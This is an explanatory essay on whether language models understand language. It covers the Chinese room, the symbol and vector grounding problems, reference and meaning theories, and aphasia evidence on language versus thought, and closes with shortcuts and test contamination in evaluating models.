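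*The causal topography of cognition* (Harnad, 2012) compares thinking to a furnace's heating, which a computer can simulate but not implement. A computer that simulates adding, by contrast, does add. Whether understanding is more like heating or adding depends on what understanding includes. Grasping how facts connect and applying them to new cases looks more like adding. If a simulated lawyer finds a clause in your contract that would make you pay for the roof, the clause is really there and you can act on the advice.

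Knowing what words mean may be different, because it may depend partly on connections to the world. Chalmers accepts that running a program can't guarantee mental states that depend on such connections. For example, if you know that it is raining where you are and someone moves you to a place where it isn't, you no longer know that, even if nothing in your head has changed. A program can't guarantee these connections by itself, but a brain can't either, and a computer can have them.

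In his later work, Searle tied understanding closely to consciousness. If he was right that understanding requires at least the potential for felt experience, we would also have to know whether a simulation could have that potential, which we can't learn from the examples of sums and storms.

### Have language models changed the argument?

In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese room partly because a program that could pass Turing's test was so far beyond existing technology as to be science fiction. That objection is out of date, because language models now hold unrestricted conversations in Chinese and can explain what a hamburger is and how it differs from the word "hamburger".

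Some writers think Searle's distinction still applies. *Do Androids Dream?*, published in Quillette in 2025 after Searle's death that September, uses the Chinese room to separate AI computation from human thought. If language models give good answers without understanding, they could strengthen his case by providing real examples. But the Chinese room can't establish that they lack understanding. The argument was only that a program doesn't guarantee understanding, and a language model contains no man whose ignorance we could check.

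Others think language models at least make the distinction between running a program and understanding less clear. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argued in 2023 that chatbots understand some of what they say the way people understand quantum mechanics, whose equations we can use to make predictions without deeply understanding why they are as they are. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said in 2024 that language models had "learned to understand human language", though his company sells the chips they run on.

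A model's answers about whether it understands are weak evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when ChatGPT was asked in 2024 whether it understood English words, it answered that it did. When asked whether Searle's Chinese room argument applied to it, it agreed that it lacked genuine comprehension. A model can learn to give either answer from human writing about the argument, and its developers can train it to favor one.

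Searle wrote that his argument applied to "any formal program you like", so he had no need to change it for language models. But they make his example harder to imagine. To produce one token of LLaMa-3.1-405B's output by hand, he would have to do roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of the model's 405 billion weights. At one operation per second, without sleep, that would take about 26,000 years. Our intuitions about a man with a rulebook may not be a reliable guide to a process of that size.

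Schank's programmers wrote rules about restaurants, but a person running a language model by hand would mostly be multiplying numbers. The Churchlands and the philosopher Andy Clark thought Searle was right about programs like Schank's but wrong about networks of simple units. Chalmers explains that in such networks a single unit may mean nothing while a pattern of activity across many units represents something. Searle could do all the multiplication without noticing a pattern that represented hamburgers, so researchers have to look for such patterns in the model itself.

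## Can a system learn what words mean from text alone?

A language model trained only on text may process the word "hamburger" millions of times without receiving a picture of one. Training links its numbers for "hamburger" to its numbers for "bun" and "ketchup", but it is hard to see what links any of them to food. Philosophers use "grounding" for whatever connects words or internal states to the things they are about.

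*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) recounts how the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the difficulty in 1990. He imagined a system that knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Looking up a word leads only to other words, which the system then has to look up too. An English dictionary might define "hill" as a small mountain and "mountain" as a large hill, which won't help anyone who knows no other English and has seen neither.

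After Searle used the Chinese room to ask whether a system understands, Harnad asked how its symbols could mean anything in themselves, and not just to the people who interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem, and was hopeful that combining symbols with neural networks would solve it.

A language model's training text provides more information than a dictionary because it also records how people use words. The model represents words as lists of numbers, called vectors, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The vector for "hill" is therefore closer to the one for "mountain" than to the one for "teaspoon". But these are still relations among words. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this new version of the grounding problem the "vector grounding problem".

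### The octopus and the bear

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no amount of text could teach a model what words mean. They defined meaning as a relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate. Someone who shouts "There's a bear behind you!", for example, intends to warn you about an animal. Training text contains the words but not the things they refer to. A model that has never perceived those things can't learn what people intend by their words, so on this definition it can't learn meaning.

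*Agentic Large Language Models* retells the story of an octopus that Bender and Koller used to illustrate their argument. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and starts to impersonate one of the islanders. The impersonation succeeds in small talk. But when the other islander asks for help fending off a bear, the octopus can't give any, because it has never had access to the world the words refer to.

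Unlike the octopus, a current language model gives sensible advice when asked how to drive off a bear with a few sticks. The octopus learned only from two people's messages, while the model's training text includes advice from people who have met bears. The bear is therefore a poor test of whether text alone is enough to learn meaning. It is harder to see how text alone could help the octopus tell which of several objects is a coconut, since it has no experience of what any other word refers to either. Someone who accepts Bender and Koller's definition can still say that the advice about bears gets its meaning only from the people who wrote the training text and the person who reads the answer.

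In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots", which join pieces of language according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. Unlike Descartes's parrots, which repeated what people had taught them, a stochastic parrot can produce new sentences, so evidence that models do this doesn't refute the description. In a 2022 survey of researchers in language technology, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

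### Reference by inheritance

One reply is that words can refer to things their user has never encountered. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a student, Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though the only substantive thing he believes about "Peano" is true of Gödel.

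According to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, the history of the word "Peano" connects Luke's use of it to Peano, since Luke's beliefs and experiences can't. Luke belongs to a community of speakers whose use of "Peano" goes back, through books and teachers, to Peano himself. If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand shaped like Luke's sentence, the trail wouldn't be about Peano, because the ants don't belong to such a community.

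Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to a model trained on the same false sentence. Bender and Koller treat the training text as bare form, but its words have histories that connect them to things. If the model counts as part of the community, its "Peano" refers to Peano too, whatever else the model lacks. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have shown that it does. They compare it with Izzy, an imaginary person who spends his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen controlled by his brainwaves. Most people would probably accept that Izzy refers to Peano when he writes the name. However, Izzy has a human brain and writes things like "Get me out of here!", so it is easier to believe that he means what he writes.

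The main objection is that inheriting a word requires an intention. Kripke held that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet hamster is no longer using it to refer to the emperor. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that expressions generally have several possible interpretations, that only the speaker's intentions and other attitudes can determine which one is correct, and that language models have no such attitudes.

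Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention can't be very demanding. Young children refer to things without being able to explain what a speech community is, so at most they need an implicit intention to use words as others do. It is an open question whether a model can have even that. Millière and Buckner describe two arguments that a model can refer without it. Koch argues that a model's design has the same effect as the intention, because it makes the model continue past patterns of use. Pepp argues that no intention is necessary, because people can pass on a word's reference by mechanical repetition. A model has no hamster to name "Napoleon", and by default it will go on using the name as its training text did. Koch's reply is therefore convincing for familiar names, but it doesn't explain what happens when a model invents one.

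### Libraries and new names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without having ideas of their own. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine what this would imply about the text models produce. Suppose a page of a Shakespeare biography falls into a photocopier, which accidentally copies it. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, but only because the biographer's word did. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning. They reserve basic meaning for what beings with beliefs, desires and intentions write.

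Language models don't just copy sentences, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that even new sentences can have derivative meaning. A simple program that replaces the name in a sentence with another name chosen at random might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The result is false but meaningful, because the words come from human text and the program preserves the sentence's structure. A program that picked every word at random could produce the same sentence only by chance, and Lederman and Mahowald don't think that sentence would mean anything. Language models are more like the first program. Their output depends on whether their training text makes sense, and they would presumably produce gibberish if they had trained on gibberish.

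New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody in the training text had ever used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald also proposed having a model draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts, which wouldn't have existed before the model drew them.

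The new name might get its reference from the user who wrote the prompt, who may have intended it to apply to whoever fits the description. But Lederman and Mahowald think the name would still refer to Robespierre if a machine had produced the prompt by chance. The reader is a more promising source, since a reader can work out who Marion Starlight is. But a reader can also make sense of words that the wind has blown into the sand, and those words don't mean anything.

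A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. This would also predict how it answers further questions, such as whether she was alive in 1800. Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if ascribing them is a good way to explain and predict its behaviour. Anyone who finds interpretationism at all plausible should treat the new names as some evidence that language models have intentions. The strength of that evidence depends on how reliably models can use new names in this way, which Lederman and Mahowald left for later work, and on whether something simpler explains the behaviour equally well. A word processor can replace "Robespierre" with "Marion Starlight" throughout a biography, but it can't answer questions about her afterwards.

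### Meaning as a web of concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that words get their meaning by referring to things. We understand "justice" although there is no obvious object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine can exist. Another of their examples is the postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps bigger than a house, and scented stamps for intelligent ants. These have no common appearance, but they are all stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter so that it will be delivered.

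According to conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mainly in how the concept it expresses relates to other concepts. The meaning of "postage stamp", for example, depends largely on its relations to payment, letters and delivery. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text contains evidence of these relations because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. They compare learning meaning from text to working out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, which is possible because gravity produced them. On this account, a model that learns the relations would learn at least part of the meaning.

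Several experiments support the second premise. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the numbers text-only models use for colour words are arranged in a pattern similar to human colour perception. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a few examples of direction words in a small grid drawn with text characters. It could then use other direction words correctly, even when the researchers rotated the whole grid. When they scrambled the directions so the relations between them no longer held, it failed, which suggests it was relying on those relations. Other researchers have matched the vocabularies of two languages well enough to translate between them, using only the relations among words within each language. This is more than the dictionary example would lead us to expect, although it still connects words only to other words.

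Relations among concepts don't always determine what a word refers to. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different substance, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have connected "water" with rain, rivers and thirst in the same way, but the word would have referred to a different substance on each planet. Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference matters for some concepts, but they treat it as one optional part of a concept's role.

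Another objection concerns holism. If a word's meaning depends on its place in the whole web, any change to the web might change the meaning of every word. You and a stamp collector would never mean quite the same thing by "stamp", or perhaps even by "letter". Supporters of the theory can say that communication needs only similar meanings, but then they have to explain how similar the meanings must be.

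The more serious objection for language models is that the connections between words may need to be linked to something outside language. Millière and Buckner point out that Ned Block's version of the theory included links to perception and action, which text-only models lack. The computer scientist Christopher Manning gives the example of someone who has never seen or heard a shehnai but learns something about the word by being told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. He concludes that models learn meanings from such connections too. Durt replies in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* that the explanation helps only people who already understand some of its words, and that even a baby understands some situations before it understands any words.

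Durt is right that the shehnai example assumes prior understanding, but this doesn't show that a system without such understanding can learn nothing. The answer may vary from word to word. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that relations fully determine the meaning of logical words such as "and" and "or", so a text-only model could learn what "or" means as completely as anyone. It could probably learn most of what matters about "treaty", and much less about how a coconut tastes.

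### Training for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that words need a connection to the world and argue that training can provide one. They set two conditions for this, taken from theories of how brain states represent things. First, an internal state must carry information about the thing it represents. Second, evolution, learning or a similar process must have selected the state because it carries that information.

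The second condition gives the state a function and so makes error possible. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals survive. Similarly, if the function of an animal's brain state is to indicate bears, the state is wrong when a rustling bush triggers it. If the state had no function, we could just as well say that it correctly indicates bears or bushes.

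Text can meet the first condition indirectly, because people who have dealt with the world wrote it. Most of us know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, but our thoughts are still about uranium. The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. But when people rank a chatbot's answers for later training, developers ask them to use truthfulness as one standard. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, the internal states that help produce true answers persist through this training because they carry information about the world, which gives them the function of tracking it.

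However, this training may select for whatever the rankers like rather than for truth. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that the automated scoring systems developers build from such rankings tend to favour confident answers. It also reports that after this kind of training, the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to its answers matched its accuracy less well. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a representation can often be wrong and still have its function, as when prey animals flee from predators that aren't there. This explains how a model could represent the world and still make many mistakes, but it doesn't show that the function of the model's representations is to track the world. If the rankers share a misconception, training rewards the model for repeating it. The argument is stronger when the reward doesn't depend on opinion, for example when a program has to run and give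 the right output.

Lederman and Mahowald object that models never trained on human feedback also produce text that seems meaningful, so this training can't be what makes the difference. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. For instance, a model that predicts legal moves in a board game might develop internal states that track the board. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of grounding matters but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

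### Meaningful words and understanding

Showing that a model's sentences have meaning doesn't show that the model understands them, since a photocopier produces meaningful sentences without understanding anything. Lederman and Mahowald say that their account doesn't require language models to understand language, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say that theirs doesn't address whether they do. Mandelkern and Linzen also distinguish between whether a model's words refer to anything and whether the model itself does.

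Inherited reference is especially weak evidence of understanding, because a speaker can refer to something while knowing almost nothing about it. Luke can refer to Peano after reading one false sentence, but he couldn't answer any question about Peano's work. Conversely, someone who understands a language might produce words that mean nothing, as when they mumble at random in their sleep.

Conceptual roles are more relevant, since grasping how things connect is part of understanding them. Suppose you ask a model how ants could prevent forgery of scented stamps, and it suggests a scent only the queen can produce. The answer depends on what stamps are for, and the model has applied this to a case that is unlikely to be in its training data. It is reasonable to count this as some evidence that the model understands the word "stamp", even if it has never been given a picture of one.

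### Images, robots and tools

Many current models train on images as well as text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in their 2026 post that images are neither necessary nor sufficient to solve the grounding problem. A model could learn which patterns of pixels go with which words without representing anything beyond the pixels. Connecting a language model to a robot needn't help either, if the model only turns spoken commands into simpler ones and learns nothing from what the robot does.

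Adding images to the training data has had mixed results. Piantadosi and Hill report that models trained on images and text match human judgements about words better than text-only models do. But a 2023 study found that such models struggled even with "left of" and "under". According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, an extensive 2026 study found that many of these models' known problems persist.

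Newer robot systems make a stronger case. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models train on images, language, and the position and movements of the robot's body. Training preserves some of their internal states because those states help the robot bring about a particular result. If such a system learns to put a cup on a shelf, the state that guides its arm to the cup has been selected for success with actual cups, rather than for producing sentences about cups that rankers liked. These systems also have the links to perception and action that Block's theory required.

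Software agents also get feedback from their world, which is mostly a computer. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it has received evidence about what "delete" means. This weakens the comparison with the octopus, which could only listen in on a cable. But *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that the feedback reaches the model mainly as more text, and changes its weights only if developers train it further on records of the agent's actions.

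Apparently nobody has tested whether acting in this way changes how a model represents words. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same model, one on the results of its own actions and the other on written records of somebody else's. If the first copy then used "delete" more accurately in unfamiliar situations, acting would have taught it something about the word that reading had not.

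## Do language and thought come apart in people?

The artificial intelligence researcher Melanie Mitchell recalled in 2026 on WBUR's *Brainwaves* that many people once believed language and thought were the same thing. If they were right, anyone who lost language would also lose thought. Researchers have tested this prediction by studying people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language after a stroke or a brain infection.

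### Arithmetic without grammar

"The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" contain the same words, so only grammar shows who died. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested three men with severe aphasia on sentences like these. Each man had to choose between a picture of what the sentence described and one with the roles reversed. None did better than chance. The researchers also gave them written arithmetic problems in which order also matters, such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59. The table shows how many answers each man got right.

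| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences (chance is 50) | 49/100 | 32/100 | 38/100 |
| Addition | 19/20 | 16/20 | 20/20 |
| Multiplication | 19/20 | 13/20 | 17/20 |
| Division | 19/20 | 11/20 | 16/20 |
| Subtraction, larger number first or second | 40/40 | 35/40 | 37/40 |
| Calculations with brackets | 45/64 | 52/64 | 43/64 |

Brackets give a calculation a structure much like that of a sentence with a clause inside it. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24. Only 7 of the men's 52 wrong answers on these problems came from working left to right, so the men nearly always respected a kind of structure they could no longer follow in sentences.

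S.A. was probably not using number words to calculate. He matched only 46% of spoken numbers between 20 and 100 to the right digits, yet he could add and subtract three-digit numbers. But all three men had kept some vocabulary, and each matched at least 60 of 66 spoken words to pictures, so the results are better evidence about thinking without grammar than about thinking without words.

Some kinds of arithmetic may depend on language more than others. *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* describes a woman who could still add and subtract fairly well but had great difficulty with multiplication and division. This may be because people learn their times tables as strings of words. But S.A. made no mistakes on the 13, 15 and 18 times tables, which few people learn by heart.

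### Causes and other people's beliefs

*Global aphasia and the language of thought* (Adams, 2020) describes how Varley and Michael Siegal tested causal reasoning in S.A., a retired police officer with severe aphasia. They showed him a picture of a car that had crashed into a tree and asked him to point to the likely cause: an alcoholic drink, a helicopter or an axe. He also arranged sets of pictures to tell a story, and scored at the 84th percentile. M.R., another man with severe aphasia, scored at the 64th.

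The researchers also tested whether the two men could follow other people's beliefs. In one task, S.A. saw that a pillbox contained buttons and had to indicate what somebody else would think was in it. The right answer was the false belief that it contained pills. This question is hard to put to someone who can't follow a sentence, so the researchers first taught him to connect a card showing a thought bubble with what a person thinks, and another card with what is true. S.A. made some mistakes but scored well above chance. M.R. answered all five belief questions correctly.

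In *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient with severely impaired grammar*, Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006) found that a third patient, P.H., was almost perfect on tasks of this kind. He also succeeded on a harder, nonverbal task about what one person believes about another person's belief. P.H. could not understand the sentence structures that people normally use to describe beliefs, such as "She thinks that the box is empty."

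### What the brain's language areas do

The language network is a set of brain areas, usually in the left hemisphere, that respond when people understand or produce language in speech, writing or sign. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review imaging studies in which people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, hold information in mind or read computer code. During these tasks, the language network mostly doesn't respond, but other brain areas do. They also cite patients with aphasia who can still plan.

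Logic is an important test because logical arguments look so much like language. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, scanned 23 adults as they judged short arguments. Each argument began with a rule, such as that a block can't be yellow if it is large. In an easy argument, the second sentence said the block was large, and the conclusion was that it was not yellow. In a harder one, the second sentence said the block was yellow, and the conclusion was that it was not large. Both take about the same amount of reading, but the second takes more reasoning. The language network responded no more strongly to the harder arguments, which suggests that it wasn't doing the reasoning. Other areas, at the front and top of the brain, did respond more strongly.

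In another task, 17 adults had to find the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, for example by reversing it. The language network responded slightly more when they were looking for a rule than when applying one. That difference was less than a quarter of the difference between reading sentences and reading nonsense words.

Kean and colleagues also gave the number lists to two men with severe aphasia. S.A., by then 78, found 19 of 25 rules, and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither man's score differed significantly from those of people of similar age without aphasia. On a standard test of completing patterns of shapes, they got 25 and 26 out of 30, well above the average for their ages.

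The language network is active during some of what we might call thought. In *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021) showed 21 people drawings of events, such as a police officer arresting a criminal or the reverse. The network responded more when people judged whether an event was plausible than when they judged which way the picture was moving. But S.A. and P.R., who have aphasia, still judged plausibility correctly for 91.0% and 84.6% of the events, compared with an average of 95.7% for people without aphasia. They did much worse at judging whether a sentence matched the same kind of drawing, scoring 60.8% and 46.4%, compared with 98.3% for the comparison group. A brain area can therefore be active during a task that people can do fairly well without it.

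Drijvers, Small and Skipper reject the idea of a compact language network. They argue that language is widely distributed across the brain, and suspect that averaging and subtracting brain scans hides this. If so, low activity in the supposed network doesn't prove that a person isn't using language. But that wouldn't explain how S.A. could solve problems about lists of numbers when he had so little language left anywhere in his brain. Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025), in *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*, regard language as critical to conscious thinking, but they call the neuroscientific evidence for this scant.

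### Do most people with aphasia reason well?

Much of the evidence from patients comes from the same few people. S.A., for example, took part in four of the studies described above. His case can show that good reasoning is possible without grammar, but not how common it is.

*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) examined records of 60 people who had had a left-hemisphere stroke. The 37 people with aphasia averaged 34.8% on the type of picture-story test that S.A. had done well on, and the other 23 averaged 60.8%. The difference was still significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, time since the stroke and the amount of damage. The groups did not differ significantly at finding what is missing from a drawing, a task that takes less reasoning. Baldo and colleagues concluded that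 language supports complex reasoning, perhaps through inner speech.

The link they found was modest, with differences in how well people understood speech accounting for about 7% of the variation in picture-story scores after the same adjustments. By the test's standards for each age, 13.5% of the people with aphasia were significantly impaired at arranging pictures, but 18.9% were at finding the missing part, which is supposed to need less reasoning.

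Kean and colleagues point out that language areas lie close to areas that do other things, and a stroke can damage both. This closeness could also explain why the 14 people with a progressive loss of language in *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* did worse than healthy people on silent videos about false beliefs. One patient who reasons well without grammar is enough to show that adults don't need grammar to reason, even if many others have lost both abilities. But language could still make reasoning easier.

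Language may matter more while people are growing up. Adults with aphasia learned to reason when they still had language, so they can't show whether a child could learn to reason without it. Some deaf children with hearing parents spend years with little or no access to speech or sign language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that such people can still learn mathematics and work out chains of causes, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. Baldo and colleagues tested a woman known as Chelsea, who had no real exposure to language until she was 32. She did well on several visual tasks but poorly on tests of reasoning. She may have missed more than language, including what other children learn by asking questions.

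### A tool for communication?

Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is mainly a tool for communication and that we don't think in it. Part of their case is that the form of languages suits speakers and listeners. Common words tend to be short, and words that depend on each other tend to be close together.

Chomsky has argued that ambiguity counts against this view, because a system designed for communication would not let a word like "bat" have two meanings. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that ambiguity is more puzzling if we think in language, since someone thinking about a bat knows whether it is an animal or a piece of sports equipment. In conversation, listeners can usually tell from context which meaning is intended, so speakers can reuse short, easy words.

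Watumull's 2024 reply, *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, argues that language, like art, has no purpose, and that it creates thoughts instead of expressing them. The patients are strong evidence that language doesn't create all thoughts, though it could create some. Kean and colleagues accept that people may use words to keep track of partial results, as they also use digits and diagrams. Even if language is mainly for communication, speech is no worse as evidence of thought, because much of what people communicate is what they think.

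### Davidson on belief and error

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in "Thought and Talk" (1975) that only creatures with language can think. He held that having a belief requires understanding that it might be false, and so requires the idea of belief itself. He thought we can get this idea only by interpreting what others say, since we then have to distinguish what a speaker takes to be true from what is true. He also held that every thought depends on a background of beliefs, so a creature that doesn't interpret speech has no thoughts of any kind.

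He added that a dog's beliefs would be strangely indefinite. We say that the dog knows its master is home. But if the master is also the president of a bank, does the dog know that the president of the bank is home? Without language, little seems to settle how the dog thinks of him. The example might show only that dogs have vague beliefs, or beliefs that don't translate well into English.

Many philosophers and psychologists reject Davidson's first step, because being wrong seems different from knowing what error is. If a crow looks for food where it hid some, finds nothing and tries elsewhere, it seems to have had a false belief and corrected it. Davidson could reply that the crow learned about the food and not about its own beliefs. Even if that's right, he still has to explain why having a belief requires more than the crow did.

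Young children are a harder case for Davidson. Adams notes that some children under four expect a person to look for a hidden object where it really is, even if that person didn't see anyone move it. If these children have no concept of false belief, Davidson must deny that a three-year-old who can talk believes there is juice in the fridge. He could answer that passing such tests takes more than a basic grasp of error.

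Evidence about babies and animals is less clear than it may seem. Fedorenko and colleagues cite impressive problem-solving by apes, crows, elephants, and octopuses and their relatives. Kean and colleagues cite evidence that babies who can't yet talk can rule out one of two possibilities and infer the other, but also evidence that children fail simple inferences of this kind at two and a half. In *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, Carey (2023) doubts that creatures without language have mental symbols for words like "or" and "not". A baby who sees that one cup is empty and reaches for another may just be trying the next cup. But a creature could still have beliefs about cups without having a symbol for "or".

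Evidence from people with aphasia can't refute Davidson's view, because they understood speech before their illness. Deaf people who grow up without a language come closer to testing it, but they often communicate by gesture, and Descartes counted the signs they invent as a form of speech.

### Fluent speech with impaired reasoning

Patients who think well but can't speak show that silence is poor evidence against thought. To test whether speech is good evidence for thought, we need cases of people who speak well but reason poorly. Fedorenko and colleagues say that reasoning can be impaired while language stays largely intact in Down syndrome, Williams syndrome (a rare genetic condition that often causes intellectual disability), schizophrenia and some brain injuries.

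These cases don't cleanly separate language from thought. Many people with Down syndrome have marked difficulty with grammar, so their language isn't intact. More importantly, people with impaired reasoning can still reason. Someone with Williams syndrome who explains why she prefers one teacher to another is combining ideas to reach a judgment, even if she can't do long division.

Poor reasoning can also show up in conversation. *Theory of mind in utterance interpretation* reports that people with schizophrenia or damage to the right side of the brain can have trouble inferring what a speaker means. It also stresses that researchers must test reasoning outside communication before concluding that the problem is general.

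Wernicke's aphasia comes closest to speech without sense. People with it may speak fluently, but their sentences can be garbled and they have difficulty understanding others. They would fail Descartes's language test, which requires suitable answers. None of these conditions produces a person who converses sensibly about almost anything but doesn't think.

### Formal and functional competence

In a 2024 paper, *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues used the evidence from brains to distinguish two abilities. Formal competence is command of the rules of a language. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of facts, a grasp of the situation and some understanding of other people. "The bridge can hold nine tonnes, so your eleven-tonne lorry can cross safely"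 is good English, but the reasoning is wrong because the lorry is too heavy for the bridge.

The paper concluded that language models had developed surprisingly good formal competence but that their functional competence was patchy. It warned readers not to infer good thinking from good grammar. Its description of models is now out of date. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, write that after long, coherent conversations with the best models, it is hard to maintain that these models don't understand language at all. They also criticise the 2025 study by Murphy and colleagues that Carchidi cited against the models. One of its questions was whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean both a kind of alien and the act of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald, who are professional linguists, weren't sure themselves, and thought the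 latest versions of ChatGPT and Claude handled it very well.

Functional competence has improved even more obviously, since current models can prove new theorems. The distinction still helps us judge evidence. A grammatical sentence about a bridge is weak evidence that its author understands bridges, but correct advice about an unusual lorry and an unfamiliar bridge is better evidence.

The brain has a separate language network, but nobody has shown that this network alone can hold a sensible conversation. Its existence therefore doesn't establish that a language model is like the network working alone, producing speech without thought. Kean and colleagues stress that people need their knowledge and reasoning systems, as well as their language network, to speak and to understand. When you ask a friend whether your lorry can cross a bridge, her language network can help her put the answer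 into words, but something else has to compare the lorry's weight with the bridge's limit. A model that answers correctly must also arrive at the answer somehow, either by comparing the weights or by a shortcut that happens to give the same result.

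## What do a machine's successes and mistakes show?

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof, and he was usually right. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions without knowing the answers, and discovered that Hans needed to see somebody who knew the answer. People tensed slightly while Hans tapped and relaxed when he reached the right number, and he stopped when they relaxed. New sums would not have exposed this, because the questioners could work those out too.

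Melanie Mitchell treats the horse as a warning for AI research in *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). She writes in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that people who study babies and animals spend years learning to design controls against this kind of error, and that AI researchers have not generally adopted such methods. One of her examples is a neural network that very accurately distinguished malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. It was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers had often appeared beside malignant lesions in its training pictures.

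### Ruling out shortcuts

A model that chooses "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" isn't just matching the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinet", but it might choose "are" regardless of the subject. Researchers can rule this out by testing the model on phrases that differ in only one respect. The table shows which verb each of three rules would choose.

| Phrase | Match the subject | Match the nearest noun | Always choose "are" |
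|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | is | are |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | are |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are | are |

Only a model that matches the verb to the subject will get all four right. If the phrases are unusual, such as "The tubas behind the lighthouse", the model is unlikely to be repeating its training text. Researchers can also control that text. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which models learned only from text where verbs were right next to their subjects. Matching the verb to the subject and matching it to the nearest noun would fit such text about equally well, but the models still chose the right verb when many words separated it from its subject.

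Test questions can also end up in the training text, along with their answers. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. People did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, but models did worse, perhaps because the 2024 questions were in their training text.

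### Small changes to familiar questions

Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, because the small ones still count. A model that subtracts the five gets 185. Mitchell reports that when researchers at Apple added irrelevant details like this to simple word problems, every model they tested did substantially worse. In most schoolbook problems every number matters, so a habit of using them all usually works, and a pupil might pick it up too.

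Researchers have made similar changes to tests of whether models can follow other people's beliefs. In one standard test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the right answer is that she thinks it contains chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had passed the original test but often failed the new one. Ullman concluded that models probably could not track what others believe.

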